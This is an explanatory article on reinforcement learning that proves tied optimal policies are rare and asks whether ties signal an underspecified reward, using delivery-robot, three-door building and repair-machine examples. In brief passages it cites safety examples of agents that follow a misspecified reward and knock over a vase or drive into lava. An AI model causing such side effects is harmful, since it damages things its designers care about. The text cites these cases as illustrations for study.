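# Reward underspecification and non-unique optimal policies in reinforcement learning

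## What are tied optimal policies, and what is an underspecified reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical feedback. A designer writes a reward function, which assigns numbers to the agent's actions and their results, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. The rule the agent follows is its policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

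Every standard finite reinforcement learning problem has at least one optimal policy. Some have several, and then the reward alone does not determine what the agent will do. If the designer cares which one the agent follows, the reward may have left something out. Reward functions with more than one optimal policy are also vanishingly rare among all those one could write for a given environment, which seems to make an omission more likely. Deciding whether ties are a symptom of badly written rewards requires exact definitions of both terms.

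### A delivery robot as a decision process

The standard model is the finite discounted Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever came before. Write $R(s,a)$ for the expected reward of taking $a$ in $s$. The agent maximises the expected value of

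$$R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 counts for 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third.

Suppose a robot is at a depot with a parcel. Its first step takes it into either the north or the south corridor, and its second step takes it to the customer, where it delivers the parcel. Delivery gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. After delivery, the robot stays in a finished state forever. The discount rate is 0.9. A vase stands in the south corridor, and the robot knocks it over if it goes that way. The reward function has no term for the vase.

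A deterministic policy $\pi$ assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action available in state $s$. The robot has a choice only at the depot, so it has two deterministic policies, "north" and "south".

The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The optimal value of the state itself, $V^*(s)$, is the largest of these numbers, and the two quantities satisfy

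$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

Both corridors have $V^* = 1$, since delivery is one step away. So $Q^*(\text{depot}, \text{north}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and $Q^*(\text{depot}, \text{south})$ is the same.

There is a second way to get to 0.9, and it is the more useful one for proofs. Count how often a policy visits each state-action pair, discounting later visits:

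$$d^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

This list of numbers is the policy's visit distribution. For "north", the entries are 1 for leaving the depot northwards, 0.9 for the north corridor, 0 for everything on the south side, and $0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 8.1$ for the finished state. For every policy the entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, so they form a probability distribution only if divided by 10. The policy's value is the sum of each entry times the matching reward, which for "north" is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

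Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use the version that counts visits to states only, which suits rewards that depend only on the state. In one of their examples an agent can stay in a state for ever or alternate between that state and a neighbour. At $\gamma = 0.9$ staying gives 10 discounted visits to the first state, while alternating gives about 5.26 to the first and 4.74 to the second. Neither vector contains any reward. The environment, the policy and the discount rate fix the visits, and the reward enters only when one multiplies. Two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ therefore have equal value from a given start exactly when

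$$(d^\pi - d^{\pi'}) \cdot R = 0.$$

### Ties and action gaps

A tie occurs when two or more actions in the same state share the maximum $Q^*$ value, as at the robot's depot. Actions with equal but lower values do not count as tied, because no optimal policy uses them.

The action gap of a state is the difference in $Q^*$ between its best and second-best actions. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) uses this definition and argues for learning rules that widen the gap, because errors in estimated values are then less likely to change which action is chosen. A tie is an action gap of zero, and a near-tie is a gap smaller than some stated amount. For example, if the electricity used to enter the north corridor reduced the robot's reward by 0.001, north would be worth 0.899 and south 0.9. The robot would then have a single optimal policy, but a learning algorithm might never detect the difference.

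The action gap is easy to confuse with the quantity Lee (2026) uses in *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*, which is the difference in value between the optimal actions and the best non-optimal action. If the robot had a third route that delivered at the third step, for a value of 0.81, the action gap at the depot would still be zero because the two best actions are tied, but Lee's quantity would be 0.09. Lee's quantity is positive in any state that has a non-optimal action, whether or not the optimal actions are tied. It affects how soon an algorithm can rule out the non-optimal actions.

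The action gap also measures the loss from only one departure from the best action, and *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) criticizes it for this reason as a measure of how far apart two policies are. For example, an agent with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$ might stay in one state and choose at every step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.9. Always taking the better action returns 10. Taking the worse action once and the better one thereafter returns $0.9 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.9$, so the gap is 0.1, but always taking the worse action returns 9. In general, a policy whose every choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best loses at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and always taking the worse action here loses exactly that amount, which is 1. With an exact tie, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the agent can depart any number of times without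 reducing its return.

### One tie gives infinitely many optimal policies

Let $A^*(s)$ be the set of actions that maximize $Q^*$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy is optimal if and only if it picks a member of $A^*(s)$ in every state. The choice in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another, so the set of optimal deterministic policies is the product $A^*(s_1) \times A^*(s_2) \times \dots$, and its size is the product of the sizes of these sets.

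Lee gives a short proof, and it carries over to stochastic policies with one extra step. Suppose $\pi$ gives positive probability only to actions in $A^*(s)$. Every such action has $Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s)$, so the average over them is $V^*(s)$ as well:

$$V^*(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V^*(s')\Big].$$

The value of $\pi$ must satisfy this same equation, which has only one solution when $\gamma < 1$. (If there were two, the equation would make their largest difference over all states at most $\gamma$ times itself, so that difference would be zero.) Hence $V^\pi = V^*$ and $\pi$ is optimal. Conversely, if $\pi$ is optimal, then $V^*(s)$ is an average, weighted by $\pi$, of numbers no greater than $V^*(s)$. The average can equal $V^*(s)$ only if all the weight is on numbers equal to $V^*(s)$, so $\pi$ uses only actions in $A^*(s)$.

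So for the robot, "go north with probability $p$" is optimal for every $p$ from 0 to 1, since $0.9p + 0.9(1-p) = 0.9$. A single tie yields a continuum of optimal policies, so a finite discounted MDP has either one optimal policy or infinitely many. Counts such as two or sixteen refer only to deterministic policies.

Those counts grow quickly. On an empty three-by-three grid with a reward for reaching the opposite corner, moving right and moving down are tied in four cells, which gives $2^4 = 16$ optimal deterministic policies. On a ten-by-ten grid, they are tied in 81 cells, which gives about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ policies. The three-by-three grid has only six shortest paths from corner to corner. It has more optimal policies than shortest paths because some policies differ only in cells the agent never enters.

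Whether such differences matter depends on how optimality is defined. The definition above requires a policy to do as well as possible from every state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) judges policies by their value from one start state. By that standard, no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent cannot reach. Below, "optimal" means optimal from every state, which is the stricter standard, unless a start state is named.

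The product structure also limits what a designer can specify with a reward function. Abel and colleagues describe a task with two states and two actions in which the agent should use a different action in each state, and either assignment is acceptable. No reward function makes only those two policies optimal. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that use the same action in both states are optimal too. Ties alone therefore cannot make the agent's choice in one state depend on its choice in the other.

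### Three meanings of "underspecified"

Writers on reinforcement learning use "underspecified", and related words such as "misspecified" and "ambiguous", for at least three different situations.

One is omission, where the reward leaves out something the designer cares about. The vase in the robot's corridor resembles a well-known example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer called Alice writes a reward that sends a robot to a pot of gold and favours dirt paths. She does not mention lava, and the robot drives into it. The paper distinguishes the proxy reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would express what the designer wants. In a passage that *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes, Stuart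 Russell describes the general danger: when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, optimisation will often push the others to extreme values, including any that somebody cares about.

A reward can also be called underspecified when the available evidence doesn't determine it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that several reward functions are typically compatible with the same policy. Someone who watches the delivery robot go north cannot tell whether delivery earns 1 or 2, or whether there is a penalty for broken vases. Each of those rewards may be complete, but the observer has too little information to tell which is the right one. This problem is usually called partial identifiability.

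The remaining use is indifference, where the reward gives two behaviours the same value. This is close to a tie, and it is easily confused with omission. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a warning from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" about the rest. Designers can also be indifferent on purpose. Abel and colleagues treat a task as, among other things, a set of acceptable policies, or a partial ordering in which the designer marks some policies as great and some as ones to avoid, and is indifferent to the rest.

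From here on, an "underspecified" reward is one that omits a distinction its designer cares about. Under this definition, the claim "a tie shows that the reward is underspecified" links two separate facts. Anyone who has the reward, environment and discount rate can compute whether policies tie, but whether the reward omits something also depends on what the designer wants, which can't be calculated from the MDP. If "underspecified" meant indifference instead, the claim would be true by definition and a designer would learn nothing from it.

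The delivery robot example separates tied optimal policies from an underspecified reward. In the older example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the robot hits the vase because the most effective route goes through it. Similarly, in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), an agent that follows the reward as written walks over a vase on the path to its goal. The delivery robot's corridors are equally long, so its reward favours neither. The example also doesn't specify whether the designer minds about the vase, which could be an heirloom or rubbish awaiting collection.

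### The inference from a tie to an omission

A property is generic if it holds for every member of a continuous family except a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a smooth distribution hits with probability zero. For a fixed environment and discount rate, having no ties is generic among reward functions, except for ties between actions with identical consequences. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) proves uniqueness with probability 1 for games with randomly perturbed rewards. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove a counterpart for a fixed reward and varying transition probabilities.

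Ties almost never occur for a generic reward, so one might infer that a reward with a tie is special, probably because its designer left out a consideration that would have separated the tied actions. The robot example makes this inference look persuasive. If the reward included a term for the vase with any nonzero weight, the two corridors would no longer have the same value. They tie only when that weight is exactly zero, which is the weight a forgotten consideration gets.

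The inference from tied optimal policies to an underspecified reward rests mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the designer's reward can be treated as a random draw from a continuum, although people tend to write rewards using zeros, ones and round penalties. The second is that a zero is better explained by the designer forgetting something than by not caring about it. In the robot example, this depends on whether the designer cared about the vase. People who accept the inference may also assume the converse, that a reward with a single optimal policy has nothing missing. A designer who checked only for ties would be relying on that assumption too.

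## Why do almost all reward functions have one optimal policy?

The proof compares the visit distributions of different policies, and we can show every step with a small example. An agent starts in a hall with three doors. Door 1 leads to room 1, while doors 2 and 3 both lead to room 2. From room 1 the agent can stay or cross to room 2, and it can never leave room 2. With three choices in the hall and two in room 1, there are six deterministic policies.

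Suppose first that the reward depends only on the state the agent is in. A reward function is then a list of three numbers, $r = (R_{\text{hall}}, R_1, R_2)$, or equivalently a point in three-dimensional space. The environment and the discount rate, 0.9, stay fixed while $r$ varies. (Uniqueness for varying transition probabilities, which Harwood and colleagues prove, needs a different argument.)

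The six policies produce only three visit distributions when the agent starts from the hall. The last column gives their values for the reward $r = (0, 0.3, 0.5)$.

| Policy | Discounted visits to hall, room 1, room 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1, then stay in room 1 | (1, 9, 0) | 2.7 |
| Door 1, then cross to room 2 | (1, 0.9, 8.1) | 4.32 |
| Door 2 or door 3, with either choice in room 1 | (1, 0, 9) | 4.5 |

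### Two visit distributions have equal value only on a hyperplane

Two different visit distributions, $x$ and $x'$, have equal value when $(x - x') \cdot r = 0$, a single linear equation in the unknown reward. For the first and last rows of the table, the difference is $(0, 9, -9)$, so the equation is $9R_1 - 9R_2 = 0$, or $R_1 = R_2$. The rewards that satisfy it form a plane through the origin. With $n$ states, they form a hyperplane, a flat set with $n-1$ dimensions.

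A hyperplane has no volume in the space around it, just as a flat sheet of zero thickness has no volume in a room. Turner and colleagues prove this in Lemma E.7 of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using the fact that a convex set containing no ball has zero volume. The lemma then assumes that the distribution of rewards is absolutely continuous, meaning that it has a joint density over the whole reward space, so every set of zero volume has probability zero. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on a cube both meet this condition, and the rewards of different states needn't be independent.

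The vectors $x$ and $x'$ must differ, because otherwise the equation becomes $0 = 0$, which every reward satisfies.

An environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions in each has $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, so there are finitely many pairs of visit distributions and finitely many hyperplanes. Each hyperplane has zero volume, so together they also have zero volume. Corollary E.8 in the same paper states that, for any finite set of vectors, the probability that two or more of them share the maximum product with $r$ is zero. The total volume is zero even for a three-by-three grid with four moves per cell, which has 262,144 deterministic policies and about 34 billion pairs of them for each starting cell.

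This count leaves out the infinitely many stochastic policies, and ties involving them are common. In the building, an agent that uses door 1 with probability 0.1 and then stays, and otherwise uses door 2, gets $0.1 \times 2.7 + 0.9 \times 4.5 = 4.32$, the same as an agent that goes through door 1 and crosses. But this tie is below the maximum. Optimal stochastic policies mix only optimal actions, so it is enough to check the deterministic policies.

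### With rewards on states, equivalent actions stay tied

Corollary E.8 shows that the optimal visit distribution from any given start is almost always unique. This doesn't imply that the optimal policy is unique, because different policies can produce the same distribution. For the reward $(0, 0.3, 0.5)$, the optimal visit distribution from the hall is $(1, 0, 9)$, and four of the six policies produce it.

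One reason is that doors 2 and 3 do the same thing. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent in a state if they have the same transition probabilities there. When reward depends only on the state, equivalent actions always have the same $Q^*$. Here both doors are worth $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and changing the three rewards can change that value, but it will still be the same for both doors.

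The other reason is that an agent which starts in the hall and uses door 2 never enters room 1, so its choice there does not affect its visits. *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (2021) makes the corresponding distinction for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If all optimal policies agree in the states they visit, they share one distribution over states. The converse fails. The paper's counterexample adds a copy of an action in a state that no optimal policy visits. The optimal state distribution is still unique, but the optimal action in that state may not be.

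Here, a policy is optimal only if it is optimal from every state, which removes the second kind of freedom in the building. In room 1, staying is worth $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3$, while crossing is worth $0.3 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.8$, so crossing is the only optimal action there. The two remaining optimal policies differ only in whether the agent uses door 2 or door 3.

Actions with different consequences can produce the same visit distribution. Turner's dissertation gives an example with three states and a discount rate of 1/2. One policy moves from the first state to the second, then to the third, and stays there. Another moves from the first state to the third, then to the second, and stays there. In both cases the discounted visits are $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, because the visit at the second step has weight $\tfrac12$, the same as all later visits combined ($\tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = \tfrac12$).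 So even if the optimal visit distribution from the first state is unique, the optimal first action may not be.

The dissertation closes this gap by comparing the actions directly. Suppose actions $a$ and $b$ have different transition probabilities in state $s$ and are both optimal. Let $\pi$ be an optimal policy. The immediate reward $R(s)$ is the same for both actions, so their values can be equal only if

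$$\sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,b)\big]\, V^\pi(s') = 0.$$

Now write $f^{\pi,s'}$ for the visit distribution of $\pi$ when it starts in $s'$. Since $V^\pi(s') = f^{\pi,s'} \cdot r$, the condition becomes

$$\Big(\sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,b)\big]\, f^{\pi,s'}\Big) \cdot r = 0.$$

This is again a hyperplane if the vector in the large brackets is not zero. It would be zero only if the visit distributions $f^{\pi,s'}$, multiplied by weights that are not all zero, summed to zero. Turner's Lemma F.104 rules this out by showing that a policy's visit distributions from different starting states are linearly independent.

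The reason is that the values of a policy determine the reward. For any $\pi$,

$$R(s) = V^\pi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s').$$

If $\pi$ has value zero from every state, the reward must be zero in every state. So no nonzero reward vector is perpendicular to all the visit distributions of $\pi$. Because there are $n$ of these distributions in an $n$-dimensional space, this means they are linearly independent.

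Lemma F.105 uses this to show that two different distributions over the next state almost never have the same expected optimal value. Its proof chooses the optimal policy $\pi$ after fixing the reward, so the hyperplane could change with the reward. This gap in the proof is easy to fix because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the union of their hyperplanes still has zero volume.

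From this, Turner derives that for almost every reward function, the optimal visit distribution from each state is unique (Lemma F.106) and the optimal action in each state is unique up to equivalence (Corollary F.16). Both results require a discount rate above zero. At a discount rate of zero, an agent rewarded only for its present state gets the same return whatever it does, so all its actions are equally good.

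### With rewards on state-action pairs, the action itself is unique

Now suppose the reward can also depend on the action. We then need six numbers to specify the rewards in the building: one for each door, one for staying in room 1, one for crossing, and one for staying in room 2. Even equivalent actions can now earn different rewards.

Any two different deterministic policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, choose different actions in some state $s$. When both start in $s$, the visit distribution of $\pi$ has an entry of at least 1 for the pair $(s, \pi(s))$, because $\pi$ takes that action immediately. The same entry for $\pi'$ is 0, because $\pi'$ never takes that action in $s$. The two visit distributions therefore differ, so the policies have equal value from $s$ only if the reward lies on a particular hyperplane. If both policies were optimal, they would have equal value from every state, including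 $s$, and the reward would have to lie on that hyperplane.

There are again finitely many pairs of policies. Turner and colleagues work with rewards on states, but their Corollary E.8 is about finite sets of vectors, so the entries can count visits to either states or state-action pairs. Almost every reward on state-action pairs therefore has exactly one optimal policy. That policy is unique even among stochastic policies, and the uniqueness extends to its actions in states that an optimal agent would never enter from the usual start.

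If the rewards in the building stay at 0.3 per step in room 1 and 0.5 per step in room 2, but using door 2 earns an extra 0.02, then doors 1, 2 and 3 are worth 4.32, 4.52 and 4.5. Crossing is still best in room 1, so the only optimal policy is to use door 2 and to cross if the agent is ever in room 1.

| | Rewards on states | Rewards on state-action pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Value of door 1 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
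| Value of door 2 | 4.5 | 4.52 |
| Value of door 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Optimal deterministic policies | 2 | 1 |

The visit distributions for doors 2 and 3 differ only in which door's entry is 1, so the two doors tie exactly when their rewards are equal. A reward that depends only on the state always makes them equal, because it gives the same reward in the hall whichever door the agent takes. All such rewards lie inside one hyperplane of the larger, six-dimensional space.

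A property is therefore generic only relative to a particular family of rewards. Having a single optimal policy is generic among the state-action rewards for this building, but among the state rewards it holds only for the half where $R_1 > R_2$, which makes door 1 best. A property that holds for almost all rewards in a large family can fail for every reward in a smaller family within it.

### Reward space divides into cones

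A reward function $r$ makes a policy optimal when the policy's value from every state is at least as great as that of every other policy. This gives a finite list of inequalities of the form $(x - x') \cdot r \ge 0$, each of which restricts $r$ to one side of a hyperplane. The reward functions that satisfy all of them form a convex region with flat sides. Multiplying $r$ by a positive number doesn't change which inequalities hold, so the region also contains every positive multiple of each $r$ in it, which makes it a cone. Turner proves this for visit distributions in Lemma F.42.

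When rewards are assigned to states, the plane $R_1 = R_2$ cuts the building's reward space in half. Where $R_1 > R_2$, the agent should use door 1 and stay in room 1. Where $R_1 < R_2$, it should use door 2 or 3, and cross if it is in room 1. On the plane, all six policies are optimal.

The policy "door 1, then cross" has no region of its own. Its visit distribution is a weighted average of the other two,

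$$(1, 0.9, 8.1) = 0.1 \times (1, 9, 0) + 0.9 \times (1, 0, 9),$$

so its value is the same weighted average of their values. An average can't exceed both of the numbers that go into it. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution dominated if it is never the unique optimum for any reward and discount rate, and they ignore dominated visit distributions in much of their analysis because some other one always does at least as well.

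An example with more regions is a hall that leads to three rooms, none of which has a way out. The agent should go to the room with the highest reward. Adding the same number to all three rewards doesn't change the best choice, so we can project the reward space along that direction onto a flat disc. The disc divides into three equal slices, one for each room, which meet at the centre. The reward $(0.5, 0.5, 0.3)$ is on the edge between the first two slices, so either of those rooms is optimal. The reward $(0.3, 0.3, 0.5)$ also satisfies $R_1 = R_2$, but it is inside the third slice, where only the third room is optimal. So only part of each hyperplane in the proof consists of rewards with more than one optimal policy. The proof counts the whole hyperplane because even that has zero volume.

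When rewards are defined on state-action pairs, the reward functions that make a given deterministic policy optimal form a full-dimensional cone. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in any environment, each deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some reward function. One such function gives 0 for the action the policy chooses in each state and −1 for any other action. Following the policy then has value 0, and departing from it once has value −1. The policy also remains uniquely optimal under small changes to this reward. At a discount rate of 0.9, changing each entry by at most $\delta$ changes each optimal action value by at most $10\delta$ and the difference between two of them by at most $20\delta$, so the policy remains uniquely optimal as long as $\delta$ is below 0.05. For the building, there are six cones in a six-dimensional space, and rewards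 with ties lie on the boundaries where cones meet.

The same facts can also be seen in the space of visit distributions. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the state-action visit distributions of all policies, including stochastic ones, form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners. The reward defines a direction, and the optimal visit distributions are the points of the polytope farthest in that direction. Usually there is one such point, and it is a corner. A whole edge or face is optimal only if the direction is exactly perpendicular to it, and turning the direction slightly is enough to leave a single optimal corner.

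The paper also gives the formula for recovering a policy from an optimal visit distribution $\omega$. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is $\omega(s,a)$ divided by the total visits to $s$. For an agent that starts in the hall and uses door 2, the formula gives door 2 a probability of $1/1$. The agent never visits room 1, so the formula gives $0/0$ there and doesn't determine whether to stay or cross.

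### What "measure zero" does not mean

A set of measure zero can still have infinitely many members. The simplest reward that produces ties is a constant one. If every state gives a reward of 1, every policy in the building collects 10 from every starting state, so all six deterministic policies are optimal. The entries of any visit distribution add up to 10, so the entries of the difference between two visit distributions add up to 0, which makes a constant reward vector perpendicular to that difference. Constant rewards therefore lie on every hyperplane in the proof. They also lie in every cone, and Turner uses them to show that no visit distribution is suboptimal for all rewards.

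A very small change to a constant reward can break ties. If the reward is 1.001 in room 2 and 1 everywhere else, the only optimal policies are to use door 2 or 3 and to cross from room 1. Other accidental ties can also be broken by arbitrarily small changes to the reward. But a small enough change to an untied reward never creates a tie, because the hyperplanes are closed sets and there are finitely many of them. For example, the state reward $(0, 0.3, 0.5)$ lies at a distance of $0.2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.14, from the plane $R_1 = R_2$, so no smaller change to the three numbers can make the rooms equally good.

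Near-ties have positive measure. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, they are equal with probability zero, but they are within 0.01 of each other with probability $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2%. The theorem covers only exact ties, so it gives no lower bound on the action gap.

Whether a tie has probability zero also depends on how the rewards are drawn. The theorem requires a joint density for all the rewards, and a continuous distribution for each one isn't enough. Suppose someone draws one number uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses it as the reward for both rooms. Each room's reward then has a continuous distribution, but the two are always equal, so there is no joint density and every draw produces a tie. A distribution that puts all its probability on a single reward function also has no joint density. If that function gives a reward of 1 in the hall and 0 in both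 rooms, the six policies tie with probability 1.

People who write reward functions do not draw them from a probability density. Turner and colleagues face a version of this difficulty in their main results, where most ways of rearranging a reward across states favour certain kinds of behaviour. They weigh all rearrangements equally, but note that designers may be more likely to specify some than others and usually try to write a good reward. The same reservation applies to ties, because the volume of a hyperplane does not measure how likely a designer's habits and aims are to produce a reward on it.

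## Are ties also rare when the environment or the discount rate varies?

The hyperplane proof holds the environment and the discount rate fixed while the reward varies. But a designer may use one reward in many environments or change the discount rate. The condition for a tie is then usually not a linear equation in the quantity that varies, so the result needs a different proof.

Take a machine that is either working or broken. It earns 1 per step while it works and 0 while it is broken, and a working machine breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step. When it is broken, the agent can choose between two repair methods, which succeed at each attempt with probabilities $p$ and $q$. At a discount rate of 0.9, always using the first method is worth

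$$\frac{900p}{19+90p}$$

from the broken state. A method that works half the time is worth 7.03, and one that works 60% of the time is worth 7.40. Subtracting the value of the second method gives

$$\frac{17100\,(p-q)}{(19+90p)(19+90q)}.$$

The two methods tie only if $p = q$. If we plot every pair $(p,q)$ on a unit square, the ties lie on the diagonal, which has no area.

### Almost every environment has one optimal policy

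Harwood and colleagues prove the general version. Their environments have $n$ states and $m$ actions in each state, and each environment is a point $x$ whose coordinates are its transition probabilities. The reward depends only on the state and must not be constant, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal in every environment. The agent starts in a state drawn from a fixed distribution $v_0$ and follows one of the $m^n$ deterministic policies.

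Let $M$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the agent follows policy $\pi$. After $t$ steps the distribution over states is $M^t v_0$, so the policy's value is

$$V^\pi(x) = r \cdot \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t M^t v_0 = r \cdot (I - \gamma M)^{-1} v_0.$$

Each entry of the inverse matrix is a polynomial in the transition probabilities divided by the determinant of $I - \gamma M$, which is never zero when $\gamma < 1$. The value is therefore a ratio of polynomials, as it was for the machine. Such functions are real analytic, meaning that near any point they equal a convergent power series.

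The difference in value between two policies, $f(x) = V^\pi(x) - V^{\pi'}(x)$, is also real analytic. An analytic function can't be zero throughout a small region and nonzero somewhere else. For example, a polynomial in one variable that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. In higher dimensions the zeros can form curves or surfaces, but a standard lemma shows that they have zero volume unless the function is zero everywhere.

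It remains to find one environment in which the two policies have different values. They must choose different actions in some state $s_a$. Let $s_b$ be a state with the highest reward. Suppose the action that $\pi$ chooses in $s_a$ always leads to $s_b$, while every other action, there and elsewhere, leads to a state chosen uniformly at random. Under $\pi'$ the agent is then equally likely to be in any state at each later step, but under $\pi$ it is in $s_b$ more often. With three states whose rewards are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, a uniform start, and $s_a$ one of the low-reward states, $\pi'$ averages 0.4 at every step. Policy $\pi$ averages 0.53 after one step and 0.49 after two. (If the agent cannot start in $s_a$, the advantage begins one step later.)

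So $f$ is not zero everywhere, and the environments in which $\pi$ and $\pi'$ have equal value have zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of policies, so almost every environment has exactly one optimal deterministic policy from the given start. A policy that is optimal from every state is also optimal from that start, so it is unique in those environments too.

In the building with three doors, doors 2 and 3 tie for every reward on states because they lead to the same room. Varying the transition probabilities as well as the reward removes this exception to the rule that ties are rare, because two doors with identical consequences are then as rare as two repair methods with $p = q$.

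However, the result depends on the restriction to rewards on states. Suppose pressing an alarm button earns 0 and any other action earns 1. This reward isn't constant, but if the agent has two other actions in each state, those two tie in every possible environment. Harwood and colleagues leave rewards on actions to future work. A theorem about such rewards would need a stronger condition than that the reward isn't constant.

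### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

Uniqueness also lets us calculate how much someone learns about an environment from its optimal policy. If $\pi$ is optimal in an environment, we can make $\pi'$ optimal instead by swapping the transition probabilities of their two actions wherever the policies differ. This swap only relabels coordinates, so it preserves volume, and each of the $m^n$ policies must therefore be optimal in an equal share of the space.

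An observer who starts with a uniform prior over environments and then learns the optimal policy can rule out all but a fraction $1/m^n$ of them. Harwood and colleagues conclude that the policy carries $\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. With three states and three actions there are 27 policies, so the policy carries about 4.75 bits. The machine example has only one choice, so learning that the first method is optimal rules out the half of the square where $q > p$. This gives the observer one bit of information but does not reveal the actual values of $p$ and $q$.

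If ties had positive volume, the regions for different policies would overlap, and learning that a policy was optimal would rule out less. How much an observer learns also depends on the prior. The same figure holds for any prior that treats the actions in each state symmetrically, but an observer who already expects the first repair method to be better will learn less than one bit on average. For any continuous prior, an observer can learn at most $n \log_2 m$ bits on average from the optimal policy.

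### Environments with impossible transitions

Harwood and colleagues consider only deterministic policies without memory. This does little to weaken the uniqueness result, because an optimal stochastic policy can mix only optimal actions, and each state has only one. Their measure over environments is a more serious limitation. Drawing all the transition probabilities uniformly at random almost surely makes every transition possible. Environments in which at least one transition has probability zero lie on the boundary of the space. That boundary has zero volume, so all of these environments could have ties without contradicting the theorem.

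Many familiar environments are on this boundary. A three-by-three gridworld with four moves per cell has $9 \times 4 \times 9 = 324$ transition probabilities, and if the moves are deterministic, 288 of them are zero. The grid stays on the boundary even if the agent occasionally slips, because the agent still can't jump from one corner to the opposite one. In a board game such as chess, the rules determine the position after each move. In text generation, if the state is the text so far and an action adds a token (a word or part of a word), each action has only one possible next state.

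An environment on the boundary need not have a tie. The analytic argument still works if we fix the list of impossible transitions and vary the remaining probabilities, provided that the two policies have different values in at least one environment with that list. There may be no such environment. For example, if every action has only one possible outcome, that outcome has probability 1, so the list allows only one environment, and the policies may tie in it.

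Allowing a new transition can break a tie, but the resulting action gap may be tiny. Suppose the north door at the delivery robot's depot sticks one time in a hundred, leaving the robot in place. Going north is then worth $0.9 \times (0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.9) = 0.8991$, while going south is still worth 0.9. The robot now has a single optimal policy, with an action gap of 0.0009.

### Ties at particular discount rates

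The discount rate can also vary while the reward and the environment stay fixed. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 immediately or a reward of 2 one step later, and neither option leads to any further reward. The options are worth 1 and $2\gamma$, so they tie only at $\gamma = 0.5$. The agent should take the 1 at lower discount rates and wait for the 2 at higher ones.

In a finite MDP, the value of a fixed policy is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$, because it is computed from $(I - \gamma M)^{-1}$, where $M$ is the policy's transition matrix. The difference between two policies' values has a numerator of degree at most $2n-1$, where $n$ is the number of states. Two policies therefore have equal value from a given state either at every discount rate or at most $2n-1$ of them.

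The better policy can change more than once as the discount rate $\gamma$ increases. If one path gives rewards of 1, 0 and 6 at successive steps, and another gives 0, 5 and 0, their values are $1 + 6\gamma^2$ and $5\gamma$. The paths tie at $\gamma = 1/3$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, and the second is better only between those rates. Two paths can also tie even if the same path is better on both sides of the tie. Rewards of 1, 0 and 4 are worth $(1-2\gamma)^2$ more than rewards of 0, 4 and 0, so the first path is better at every rate except $\gamma = 1/2$, where they tie.

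*Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) uses the known result that the discount rates from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, with the same set of optimal deterministic policies throughout each interval. The set changes only at the "irregular points" between intervals. Because values change continuously with the discount rate, any policy that is optimal just below or just above an irregular point is also optimal at the point itself. In the first example, taking the 1 is optimal below 0.5, waiting is optimal above it, and both are optimal at 0.5.

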